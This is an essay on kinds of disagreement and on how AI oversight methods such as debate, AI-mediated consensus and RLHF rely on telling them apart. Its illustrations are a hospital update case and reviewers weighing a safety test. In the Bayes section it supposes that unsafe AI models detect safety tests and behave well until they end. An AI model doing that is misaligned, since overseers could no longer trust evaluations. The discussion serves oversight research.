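# Factual, inferential and value disagreements, and why AI oversight depends on telling them apart

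## The kinds of disagreement and the oversight methods at issue

People may disagree about what the facts are, what the facts show, what a word means, or what matters. Philosophers have long argued over where to draw these lines and whether anyone can draw them cleanly. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence, because developers shape and supervise AI systems largely by collecting human judgements, and those judgements conflict. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that such judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data and learning people's preferences to auditing AI systems and overseeing them during a task. They list "plural and contested values" and "expertise-limited verification" as separate weak points in human supervision. People want different things, and they also cannot always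 tell whether an answer is right. Either problem can lead two overseers to give opposite verdicts, and the verdicts alone do not show which problem caused the disagreement.

### One proposed action and four disputes

An AI agent maintains a hospital's computers. Tonight it proposes installing a security update on the patient records server, which will make the records unavailable for about twenty minutes. Two people, Ruth and Daniel, must approve or refuse the action. Ruth approves and Daniel refuses, but no one can tell from their votes alone why they disagree.

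In a *factual disagreement*, the parties hold incompatible beliefs about how the world is, was or will be. For example, Ruth may believe that last night's backup finished while Daniel believes that it failed. They can settle this by checking the backup log. Many factual disagreements are much harder to settle. If Ruth says criminals will exploit the hole in the old software this week and Daniel says they won't, nobody can look up the answer tonight, but one of them is still wrong.

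In an *inferential disagreement*, the parties accept the same evidence but draw different conclusions from it. For example, two overseers, Ruth and Daniel, have both read a report that an update ran without a fault on a spare copy of a server. Ruth concludes that the update will run on the real server. Daniel notices that no doctors were logged in to the spare copy, so he thinks the test shows very little about the real one. Giving Daniel the report again would not help. The two of them have to go through the reasoning and ask how likely a clean test would have been if the update were faulty, which they could estimate as a probability. They could also run a better test, which would give them new evidence and perhaps reduce how much they have to infer.

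In a *verbal disagreement*, the parties use a word differently, and the dispute shrinks or vanishes once they replace the word. For example, the hospital's rules might allow changes at night only if they are "reversible". Ruth says this one is, because the technicians can put the old version back. Daniel says it isn't, because a nurse who cannot see an allergy record at three in the morning never gets those twenty minutes back. They agree about everything that will happen, so if they each said what they meant without using "reversible", they would have little left to argue about except what the rule ought to forbid. That question can be serious. The forum post *Four Types of Disagreement* gives a harmless example, in which two animal lovers quarrel over whether a plant-based meal from a big fast-food chain is "vegan", but cautions that a dispute over whether a fetus is a "person" most likely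 involves a question of values.

Finally, Ruth and Daniel might agree on all of this, including the chances of a leak and of someone coming to harm during the outage. Ruth thinks that protecting the privacy of every patient on file is worth a small risk to the few in the emergency ward tonight, and Daniel disagrees. In a *value disagreement*, the parties differ over what is good, right or important, or over how much each thing counts. No log or test can settle it. They might reason from a value they share, look for an option they can both live with, or accept the decision of someone entitled to make it. For example, they could print the emergency ward's records before updating, which would deal with tonight's problem without changing what either of them cares about.

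Real disputes usually mix several kinds of disagreement. Daniel may object to the backup, the test and the word all at once. The *root disagreement* is the one that doesn't follow from another and would remain if the others were settled. A *crux* is a claim on which a person's conclusion depends, so that changing their mind about it would change the conclusion. The backup is Daniel's crux if seeing that it had finished would lead him to approve the update, but not if he would then object to the test report instead. People may not know their own cruxes, and *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests one reason is that arguing about something "objective" is more comfortable than admitting that you care about different things.

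The same post has a separate category for strategy, where people share a goal but differ over how to reach it, though its author concedes that such disputes are arguably factual. On the definitions above they are factual or inferential, since they concern what would work. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) poses a harder problem for these distinctions, because it describes conflicts of value as partly conflicts over which facts matter and how. Ruth may ask for figures on data theft while Daniel asks for figures on medication errors. Both sets could be accurate, and the choice between them reflects what each overseer is worried about.

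### Three ways of turning judgements into oversight

Ruth and Daniel can read a log, but if the agent had rewritten the hospital's whole records system, neither of them could check the result line by line. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that people, or weaker models, use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Debate is one such method, and researchers have adapted consensus-building to the same purpose. Preference aggregation is older and more widely used, and it normally relies on people who can compare two answers.

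In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a *judge*, who is a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for "a question or proposed action", so the hospital update would qualify. One system would argue for installing it and the other against, in short alternating statements, and the judge would decide which had given the most true and useful information. Developers train the debaters only to win, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy. The method's input is one verdict per debate. Its output is a winner and, after many rounds of training, a system whose first answer should survive an opponent's attack, so that users can accept the answer without running a debate. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single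 AI system argues for one answer to the judge.

*Consensus-building* methods look for a position that the parties can share. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system of language models named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Participants each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate group statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as ballots. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The method uses people's opinions, rankings and critiques to produce a statement that the group should be willing to endorse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses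 AI models as the participants. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then receives either their agreement or a narrower dispute.

*Preference aggregation* means combining many people's rankings or comparisons into one ranking, score or decision, as elections do. The standard form in AI is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Paid annotators see two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is fitted to a large number of comparisons, usually with no reasons attached,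 and gives any response a single score.

Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judgement of better or worse has factual and value-laden parts. An annotator's comparison records both as a single choice. They give three statements that an annotator might prefer to the alternative: that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants, and that many people dislike rain.

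### Questions with a known answer

To test whether an oversight method works, an experimenter needs *ground truth*, a correct answer known independently of the method being tested. The log would provide this for the backup. The choice between everyone's privacy and tonight's patients has no comparable source of ground truth, so the experimenter cannot score an overseer's verdict as right or wrong without first taking a side.

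Debate is meant to answer questions for which no other source of truth exists, because if one did, developers could train on it directly. Irving and Askell recognized early that without such a source, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They proposed starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then moving gradually to harder and more value-laden ones. They expected the later steps to be difficult.

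Researchers have mostly stayed on the first steps, with good reason. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted topics with a verifiable answer on which laypeople would still have some prior belief. These criteria conflict, because the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an objective answer. They chose scientific and technical developments (supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, images of black holes) and wrote a true and a false statement about each. They explain that subjective questions would have shown whether a debate changed the judges' views but not whether it improved their judgement, and a change of view alone is no use as a training signal for honesty.

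Studies that seem to be about values are often about facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and scored people on whether they judged the claims correctly. The claims are controversial because many people reject them, but they still have correct answers. Jiang and colleagues define their setting so that every question has one correct answer and at least one of the two models starts out holding it.

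Work on deliberation, by contrast, deals with questions that have no answer key, such as what the voting age should be. Experiments on the Habermas Machine therefore measured how far participants endorsed the statements it produced, and whether they ended up less divided. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) treats political deliberation on subjects such as climate policy, migration and bioethics as having no verifiable answers. It proposes aiming instead for a "meta-consensus", in which people may still disagree sharply about what to do but share an understanding of why they disagree. That seems a sensible aim for disagreements about values, but not enough for a factual question that can be checked, such as whether a backup has finished.

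So one body of experiments scores methods on accuracy, and another scores them on approval. A high score in either is weak evidence of how well the same method would do on the other's questions.

### What each method takes for granted

The central claim to test is that each family of oversight methods depends on an assumption about the kind of disagreement it is used on, and that its users usually don't state that assumption.

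In the hospital case, debate can settle a disagreement about the backup, because one debater can quote the log and the judge can see who is right. If the debaters disagree about how to weigh privacy against a risk to tonight's patients, the judge will still name a winner, but the verdict may reflect little more than the judge's own priorities. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two systems arguing over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or to Bali. The judge is the person who is going, so nobody else's wishes are considered. Irving and Askell say that they write mainly about aligning AI with one individual's values, because this is hard enough already.

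A mediator modelled on the Habermas Machine might get Ruth and Daniel to sign a statement that the update should go ahead once the emergency ward has its printed records. This is a fairly good way to resolve a conflict of values, but it can't establish whether a backup exists. Tessler and colleagues say that the original design deliberately prioritized combining opinions fairly over checking their substance. Disagreement resolution between two models carries the opposite risk. It suits disputes that have a right answer. If the dispute were really about values, one model could adopt the other's answer, and the judge might mistake their agreement for a factual finding.

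According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF usually assumes that when annotators disagree, aggregating their answers recovers the true signal. That is reasonable if the disagreement is error. But if six hundred annotators out of a thousand approved the hospital update, the total would be the same whether the other four hundred doubted the backup, read "reversible" as Daniel does, or put tonight's patients first. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A better question would resolve that disagreement. If the annotators want different things, the solution might be to train models that suit different people. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some annotators may have no view at all and click only because they have to. Their answers don't reflect any of the four kinds of disagreement,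 but they enter the data as if they did.

Others have made related criticisms. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that standard practice in AI development often obscures or eliminates disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes differences between annotators to ambiguity, interpretation and plural values as well as to mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, argues that averaging "presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". It extends this criticism to reward models only as a hypothesis.

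The assumption often does no harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one response is plainly better than another, differences between annotators are mostly random error and averaging is right. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise leave ordinary requests to ordinary methods. They focus on requests where objectives conflict, where the people affected hold different values, or where the system lacks information it needs. They want each of these handled differently, and when information is missing, the system may only need to ask the user a question.

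Irving and Askell's advice for contested questions depends on this kind of diagnosis. If a system recognises that a question hinges on disagreement between people, they suggest it should choose an action that is reasonable either way, or hold off and leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think holding off is usually safe, though at the hospital it leaves the security hole open for another night. The advice helps only a system or an overseer that can tell such a question from one that checking the log would settle.

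The central claim could be wrong. Facts and values may be too entangled for anyone to tell which kind of disagreement is which. Or the oversight methods may work about equally well on every kind, in which case telling them apart would be of little use.

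## Disagreements about values

The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave an influential description of value disagreements, such as Ruth and Daniel's over privacy and patient safety, in a 1941 essay. The essay, in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963), distinguishes two senses of "disagreement". Two people *disagree in belief* when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. They *disagree in attitude* when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and neither is content to let the other's attitude stay as it is. Stevenson uses "attitude" for any disposition for or against a thing, such as love, hatred or approval. For example, two men who plan to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes, because they can't both get what they want.

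People can disagree about what attitudes others hold without having different attitudes themselves. Two people who disagree about whether most voters will support a new tax haven't said whether they like the tax, and a count of the votes will settle their disagreement.

### How attitudes shape an argument

Moral arguments usually contain disagreements in both belief and attitude. Stevenson imagines a union representative who says a company ought to pay its workers more and a company representative who says it ought not to. They have opposed attitudes to the pay rise, and they may also have different beliefs about how much the cost of living has gone up or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

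Stevenson argues that the attitudes determine which of these beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it won't change what either side wants. The cost of living is relevant because changing one side's mind about it might change what that side wants. The attitudes also determine when the argument is over. The union will stop pressing its figures once the company agrees to the rise, even if the company still doubts them. But if both sides agree on every figure and the company still opposes the rise, neither will consider the argument settled.

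This helps to explain why Ruth and Daniel might ask for different figures. But Stevenson's standard of relevance is psychological. A belief is relevant if it is likely to change somebody's attitude, so a false rumour about the union leader's private life could be relevant too. Most people would want to call the rumour irrelevant even if it changed people's attitudes. To do so they need a view about what *ought* to change an attitude, and they may disagree about that as well.

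Beliefs still strongly influence attitudes. A child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it, and the company might drop its opposition if it learned how badly its workers are living. Stevenson denies only that agreement in belief must produce agreement in attitude. Two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic and overlook no evidence, and still want different things because they differ in temperament, upbringing or social position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of a boy who accepts everything his mother believes about the dangers of football and wants to play anyway.

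Stevenson presents this as a logical possibility and declines to say how often it occurs. He thinks it is useful to assume, as a working rule, that science can settle every dispute about values, because the assumption makes people look for the facts they disagree on, but he sees no good reason to believe it. If agreeing on the facts doesn't settle a dispute, the parties can still go to arbitration, play on each other's emotions, or give up on a peaceful settlement.

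### Three accounts of what the parties disagree about

In Stevenson's view, people use moral language mainly to influence each other's attitudes. Many philosophers reject this, and they give different accounts of what people are doing when they disagree about values. Two cases help compare these accounts. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman 2021) describes Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who thinks that it isn't. The other case is about taste: one person finds sardines tasty and another doesn't.

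If a value disagreement is a clash of attitudes, Jane and Eric disagree because she is against eating meat and he isn't, and they can't both be satisfied if she wants everyone to stop. This explains why people care so much about winning moral arguments. One difficulty is that some people may make moral judgements without being moved by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers cite psychopaths as possible examples. Such a person could tell Eric that eating meat is wrong while having no attitude against it, and they would still seem to disagree. The sardines case is easier to explain, because two people with different tastes disagree if they are choosing a shared dinner, but not if they are strangers with their own plates and neither minds what the other likes.

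Some philosophers suspect that people call a clash of attitudes a "disagreement" only because they assume that a clash of beliefs lies behind it. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley tested this in *Disagreement without belief* (2021) by giving two hundred people a story about two friends, Buba and Kiki, who both think that a film and a restaurant would be equally good ways to spend the evening. Their community despises indecision, so they arbitrarily pick different options, and each refuses to do anything else. Of the respondents who understood the story, 80% said that Buba and Kiki disagree. So people use the word even when nobody has a conflicting belief about what is best. Jane and Eric's dispute may be of a different kind, though, because neither Buba nor Kiki thinks that the other has chosen badly.

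Moral realists believe that there are moral truths which don't depend on what anyone thinks. On their view, Jane and Eric contradict each other and at most one of them is right, just as when one person believes that the Earth is more than four thousand years old and another denies it. This fits the way people argue about meat, since they offer reasons and think the other side is mistaken. It fits disagreements about sardines much less well. Kölbel points out in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) that if two people disagree about how many others are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted and look again. People who disagree about sardines don't assume that anyone has made an error, and a realist about taste has to explain the difference.

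Psychologists often build the realist's picture into their measurements without meaning to take a side. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 people to rate claims about science, religion, politics or morality from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and then to say how much they disagreed with invented characters who had given other ratings. Both the gap between the ratings and the extremity of the participant's own view predicted the answers. This is good evidence that the difference in ratings alone is a poor measure of how much people feel they disagree. The study can't show whether people think of moral disagreement as a clash of beliefs, because rating moral claims as true or false already presupposes that they are things to believe or disbelieve.

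One way to avoid blaming either diner is to say that "sardines are tasty" just means "I like sardines". Both diners are then right, but they no longer contradict each other. This problem is more serious for Jane and Eric, whose dispute is a standard example of moral disagreement. "I disapprove of eating meat" and "I don't disapprove of it" can both be true when said by different people, so on this reading Jane and Eric don't disagree. Kölbel has a further objection that applies even to taste. Suppose that on Monday he believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday he has looked at more paintings and thinks Monday's belief that Matisse is better was false, but it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. Believing that Matisse is better must therefore be different from believing that he prefers Matisse.

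Kölbel wants to say that the diners really do contradict each other and that neither is wrong. He calls a disagreement *faultless* if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to rule this out:

1. Ann believes that sardines are tasty, and Ben believes that they aren't.
2. If sardines are tasty, Ben believes something untrue.
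3. If sardines aren't tasty, Ann believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel rejects step 4 as it stands. He thinks that a single claim can be true from one person's perspective and untrue from another's, and that you make a mistake when you believe something that is untrue from your own. Ben could still be wrong, for example because he has forgotten what sardines taste like. And on some subjects, such as the number of chairs in a room, anyone who understands the claim knows that two people who disagree can't both be right.

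He includes moral value among the possible subjects of faultless disagreement, though he argues mostly from taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. Extending the idea to Jane and Eric raises a problem. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its belief. This causes no difficulty when people disagree about the taste of sardines. But if Jane finds that a thoughtful friend sees nothing wrong with eating meat, she may well feel that she ought to re-examine her reasons. It is hard to see why she should if each view can be correct for the person who holds it.

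Realists can accept a weaker kind of faultlessness, in which neither person has reasoned badly but one of them still has a false belief. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends this for morality, and Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about taste is also compatible with realism. Kölbel finds this puzzling. Poor evidence can mislead careful people, but the people in these examples are supposed to have all the relevant evidence. He asks in what sense their method was flawless if it still led one of them to a false belief.

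None of these accounts fits both cases well. Perhaps taste and morality are different, and a realist about meat-eating doesn't have to be a realist about sardines. Tersman notes that the rival camps mostly agree on which disputes count as moral disagreements. They can also agree that clashes of desire usually accompany these disputes, and that conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts often cause them. So researchers can study value disagreements without choosing an account. The choice matters when someone asks whether a verdict on Jane and Eric's dispute could be correct, because a realist thinks it could be, regardless of who is judging.

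### Basic values, derived values and weights

Someone may favour the death penalty only because they want fewer murders and believe that executions deter murderers. Their support is then a *derived* value, which follows from another value together with a belief about the facts. A *basic* value is one that a person doesn't hold for the sake of another value. Facts alone don't produce a derived value. For example, the fact that a policy makes people healthier is a reason to support it only if health is good, a premise so obvious that people rarely state it.

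If an opponent of the death penalty also wants fewer murders but doubts that executions deter anyone, the root disagreement may be factual. Tersman describes a similar possibility for differences between cultures. One society might accept polygamy and another condemn it because they apply the same principle to different living conditions. The philosopher John Mackie recognised this possibility but didn't think it explained much.

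To find out whether a value is derived, one can ask whether the person would keep it after giving up the factual belief behind it. Somebody who became convinced that executions deter nobody and still supported them would probably have another reason, such as thinking that murderers deserve to die. People often can't say in advance whether they would keep the value.

People can also share all their basic values but weigh them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two medical researchers who agree about what two treatments would do. There isn't enough money to develop both, and they disagree about which disease to cure. Suppose one project would save 10 lives and the other would free 1,000 people from chronic pain. One researcher, Maria, thinks saving a life is worth as much as freeing 50 people from pain, while her colleague Tom puts the figure at 200. For Maria, saving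 10 lives is worth as much as freeing 500 people from pain (10 × 50), so she prefers the pain project. For Tom, it is worth as much as freeing 2,000 (10 × 200), so he prefers to save the lives. If the life-saving project would save 30 people instead, the figures would be 1,500 for Maria and 6,000 for Tom. Both would then prefer to save the lives, though neither would have changed their values.

This only works because Maria and Tom each care about both ends. In one of Stevenson's examples, Mrs Smith wants to invite the social elite to a party and Mr Smith wants to invite his old poker friends. If Mr Smith gives social standing no weight, a grander guest list won't appeal to him more. The Smiths may have to invite some of each, or hold two parties.

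### The full-information test

All this suggests a way to identify disagreements about values. Give both people all the evidence, let them reason carefully, and see whether they still disagree. The argument for this test goes as follows:

1. Two people have the same evidence about everything that bears on their dispute, and neither has made an error in reasoning.
2. People who have the same evidence and make no errors reach the same factual conclusions.
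3. So these two agree about the facts.
4. They also mean the same things by their words.
5. If people disagree, but not about the facts, what the facts show or the meaning of a word, they disagree about values.
6. So if these two still disagree, they disagree about values.

Premise 2 is the weakest. In Kölbel's example, Rob thinks Brazil will probably win the World Cup and Mark doesn't. They have shared all their evidence and each has responded to it correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different probabilities. Many philosophers of probability think this can happen. If they are right, a dispute about football results can persist despite full information and careful reasoning, even though it isn't a dispute about values.

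This objection doesn't apply to Stevenson's own claim, which is about two people who share all their *beliefs*, while the test requires only that they share their evidence. But his version is much harder to use, because an investigator would have to check that the two people's beliefs match, including how confident they are in each, before attributing the remaining difference to values.

Premise 5 assumes that facts and values can be separated, which is not obvious for words like "cruel" that seem to both describe and condemn. Even if the conclusion is true, it leaves open whether the remaining dispute has a right answer. Davis's *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* discusses a view that the philosopher Crispin Wright once held. On this view, two people can have all the relevant information, apply the same standards and still disagree without either having reasoned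 badly, though only one of them is right.

The test can also miss value disagreements. If Eric gave up meat after learning how farmers treat pigs, he and Jane would stop disagreeing. But they might still have differed over what matters before then, because learning this might have made Eric care about pigs for the first time.

Nobody can put real people in the test's conditions, so the evidence about which disagreements would survive is indirect. Tersman reviews some of it. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and concluded that they differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, in ways that different factual beliefs couldn't explain. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett later attributed higher rates of certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They traced it to settlers whose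 ancestors had herded animals, and who needed a reputation for retaliating to deter cattle thieves. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that this difference would persist even if everyone knew the facts.

Realists reply that self-interest, prejudice and lack of imagination distort moral thinking, and that correcting them might remove much of the disagreement. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued moral philosophy independently of religion for only a short time. David Brink adds that many people have never tried to make their moral beliefs systematic. Brink's point seems a fair objection to the culture-of-honour evidence, since Cohen and Nisbett weren't studying people who had thought their views through. But it also makes it harder for persistent disagreement to count against realism, because a realist can always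 say that somebody hasn't reflected enough, and Tersman observes that philosophers' descriptions of proper reflection are rather vague.

### Would people's values converge?

The best-known description of proper reflection is *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's term for an idea that goes back to Nelson Goodman. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises both until they fit together.

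*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates the method with famous thought experiments. A person begins with three judgements. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. But a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five. The person then considers the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle supports the judgements about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley. The method allows the person either to give up the judgement about diverting the trolley or to look for a better principle.

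Critics since the 1970s, including Peter Singer and Richard Brandt, have objected that people who start from different judgements may end up with different but equally coherent systems. If so, the method would justify conflicting moral views and couldn't settle disputes between them. Some defenders accept that more than one view can be justified. Others hope that considering a wider range of background theories will make disagreements easier to resolve.

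Freivogel tested the objection with a computer model. Each simulated person has opinions on some of seven sentences, and randomly generated arguments connect the sentences. The person adjusts principles and judgements to increase a score:

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the principles fit the judgements. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the judgements match the person's original ones. With these weights, the simulated person in the trolley example keeps the principle and gives up the judgement that a bystander may divert the trolley.

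Freivogel then compared pairs of simulated people who faced the same arguments but started from different judgements. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one equilibrium that met all the model's conditions, and in 648 of these, or about 27%, both reached the same one. In a larger group of pairs, the share whose judgements were compatible, meaning that someone could hold all of them without contradiction, rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. Part of this rise occurred because reflection removed contradictions within each person's own judgements. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with everyone else's.

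When he tried every possible starting position, about 870 for a typical set of arguments, they led to only 22 final positions. So reflection ruled out many views, but every sentence was still accepted in at least one final position and rejected in another.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) got a more discouraging result in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They simulated groups of ten people who consider cases one at a time. When a person's intuition about a case conflicts with their principle, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or change how strictly they apply it. They designed the model so that every individual would reach an equilibrium, but unless the ten had a lot in common at the start, they ended up with close to ten different equilibria. Starting everyone with the same principle helped, but the more intuitions people had, the further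 apart they still tended to finish, because each conflict was another chance to revise the principle in a different way. The whole group reached a shared equilibrium only under very limited conditions, when members also had much else in common, such as the order in which they considered the cases.

These models provide little evidence about how far real people would agree. Most of the simulations start from random judgements or intuitions, whereas real people share a good deal of biology and culture. The simulated people also never talk to each other. Freivogel suggests that people who discover that others have reached a very different equilibrium should take this as a reason to re-examine their own, which could bring them closer together. He leaves open whether it might polarise them instead.

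In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's models, people who start with the same values can still come to disagree. Two simulated people can begin with the same principle and the same intuitions, then diverge because one keeps the principle and the other keeps an intuition that conflicts with it. If human reflection works at all like this, a disagreement that survives careful thought may come from the thinking itself, and two people might have avoided it by considering the same cases in a different order.

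## Disagreements about inference and about words

People who start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence can also reach different conclusions. Suppose two reviewers, Priya and Lars, are deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release, and both initially think it is 50% likely to be safe. The model passes a safety test. Neither disputes the result, but Priya now thinks the model is about 90% likely to be safe, while Lars thinks it is about 51% likely.

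Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, explains how both of them can have reasoned correctly. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

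The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Priya thinks safe models pass this test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, so her ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. A pass raises her odds that the model is safe from 1:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%. Lars agrees about safe models but thinks unsafe ones pass 90% of the time, because they can often detect the test and behave well until it ends. His ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass barely changes his odds.

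This is an inferential disagreement, and more evidence of the same kind would widen it. If the model passed three such tests and the results were independent, Priya would be 99.9% sure that it was safe and Lars only 54%. They would do better to study the test. For example, they could build 20 models they know are unsafe and count how many pass. Priya expects about 2 and Lars about 18. Their inferential disagreement comes from a factual one about how often unsafe models pass.

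That isn't always so. A third reviewer, Noor, trusts the test as much as Priya does, but she began by thinking the model only 10% likely to be safe. The pass moves her odds from 1:9 to about 1.06:1, so she ends at 51%, the same as Lars. Nobody could tell from their verdicts that Lars distrusts the test, while Noor initially distrusted the model. A second, independent pass would separate them, raising Noor to 91% and Lars only to 53%.

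Noor's starting figure is her *prior*, the probability she gave the claim before seeing the evidence. If she based it on the record of earlier models, she can show Priya that record. If she has no basis for it, she and Priya are like Kölbel's football fans, who differed only in their priors.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence and never show it to each other. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

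For example, suppose one of the hospital's nine servers has failed, and each is equally likely to be the failed one. Servers 3 and 4 hold the patient records. Ruth's monitor shows only which group the failed server belongs to, 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Daniel's monitor uses the groups 1–4 and 5–8, with 9 on its own. Each knows how the other's monitor works but can't see its reading. The failed server is number 1. Ruth's monitor shows 1–3, so she puts the chance that patient records are affected at one in three. Daniel's shows 1–4, so he puts it at one in two.

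They take turns saying their probabilities aloud. Ruth says one in three, Daniel says one in two, and Ruth says one in three again. Daniel can learn something from her repeated answer, even though it sounds stubborn. If server 4 had failed, Ruth's monitor would have shown 4–6. On hearing Daniel say one in two, she would have realised that his monitor showed 1–4, and so that the failed server had to be number 4. She would have switched to certainty. Since she didn't, Daniel rules out server 4 and moves to one in three.

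*Public Disagreement*, a paper on persistent public differences in belief, recounts that John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that exchanges like this eventually lead people with a common prior to agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on how many messages this takes. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages at most proportional to 1/(δε²), however complicated the subject is. For estimates within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, the upper limit is 1,000 messages times some constant, and for 5 points it is four times as high. The same paper treats a common prior as too strong an assumption for people and AI systems, which can't be expected to start with the same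 prior on every task.

So if two people talk for a long time and still knowingly disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. The obvious candidate is the common prior. Priya and Lars both started at 50%, but they never shared a prior in Aumann's sense, which covers everything relevant, including how often unsafe models pass tests.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson argue that random influences on belief, together with people's prior beliefs that they reason better than others, can explain most disagreements. But people criticise others by standards that would condemn such priors, so Cowen and Hanson infer that typical disagreements are dishonest. This is a fair challenge to anyone who discounts an opponent's view merely because it is someone else's. It doesn't obviously apply to Noor, whose low starting figure was about an AI model, not her own reasoning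 ability.

A less accusing explanation comes from Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), which identifies four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but omits from his summary of the theorem. One is that the two people commonly know which prior they share, and another is that they commonly know that each of them revises it correctly. Daniel needed something like the second in the server example. He could rule out server 4 only because he was sure that Ruth had listened to him and worked out what his answer implied. If he had suspected that she was tired and repeating herself, he would have learned nothing.

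People do seem to have such suspicions. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave people in an experiment enough information to reach agreement, but they continued to disagree. Participants used information properly when they saw it directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from what others did. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of each other's decision-making. If so, Ruth would do better to show Daniel her monitor than to keep telling him her conclusion.

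Aumann's theorem is about probabilities only, so two people who meet all its conditions can still disagree about values.

### Deep disagreements

Priya and Lars could settle their dispute by counting how many unsafe models pass, but only if both would accept the count. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) asks what happens when people don't share the background they need to agree on what would settle a dispute.

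Fogelin starts with what he calls *normal* arguments, in which the parties share enough beliefs, preferences and procedures to have a way of resolving their disagreement. Two people discussing an errand may disagree about whether to pick up the fish or the ice cream last, but both take it for granted that ice cream melts and that nobody wants rotten fish. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record books. If one of them asked why anybody should trust record books, the other wouldn't know how to continue.

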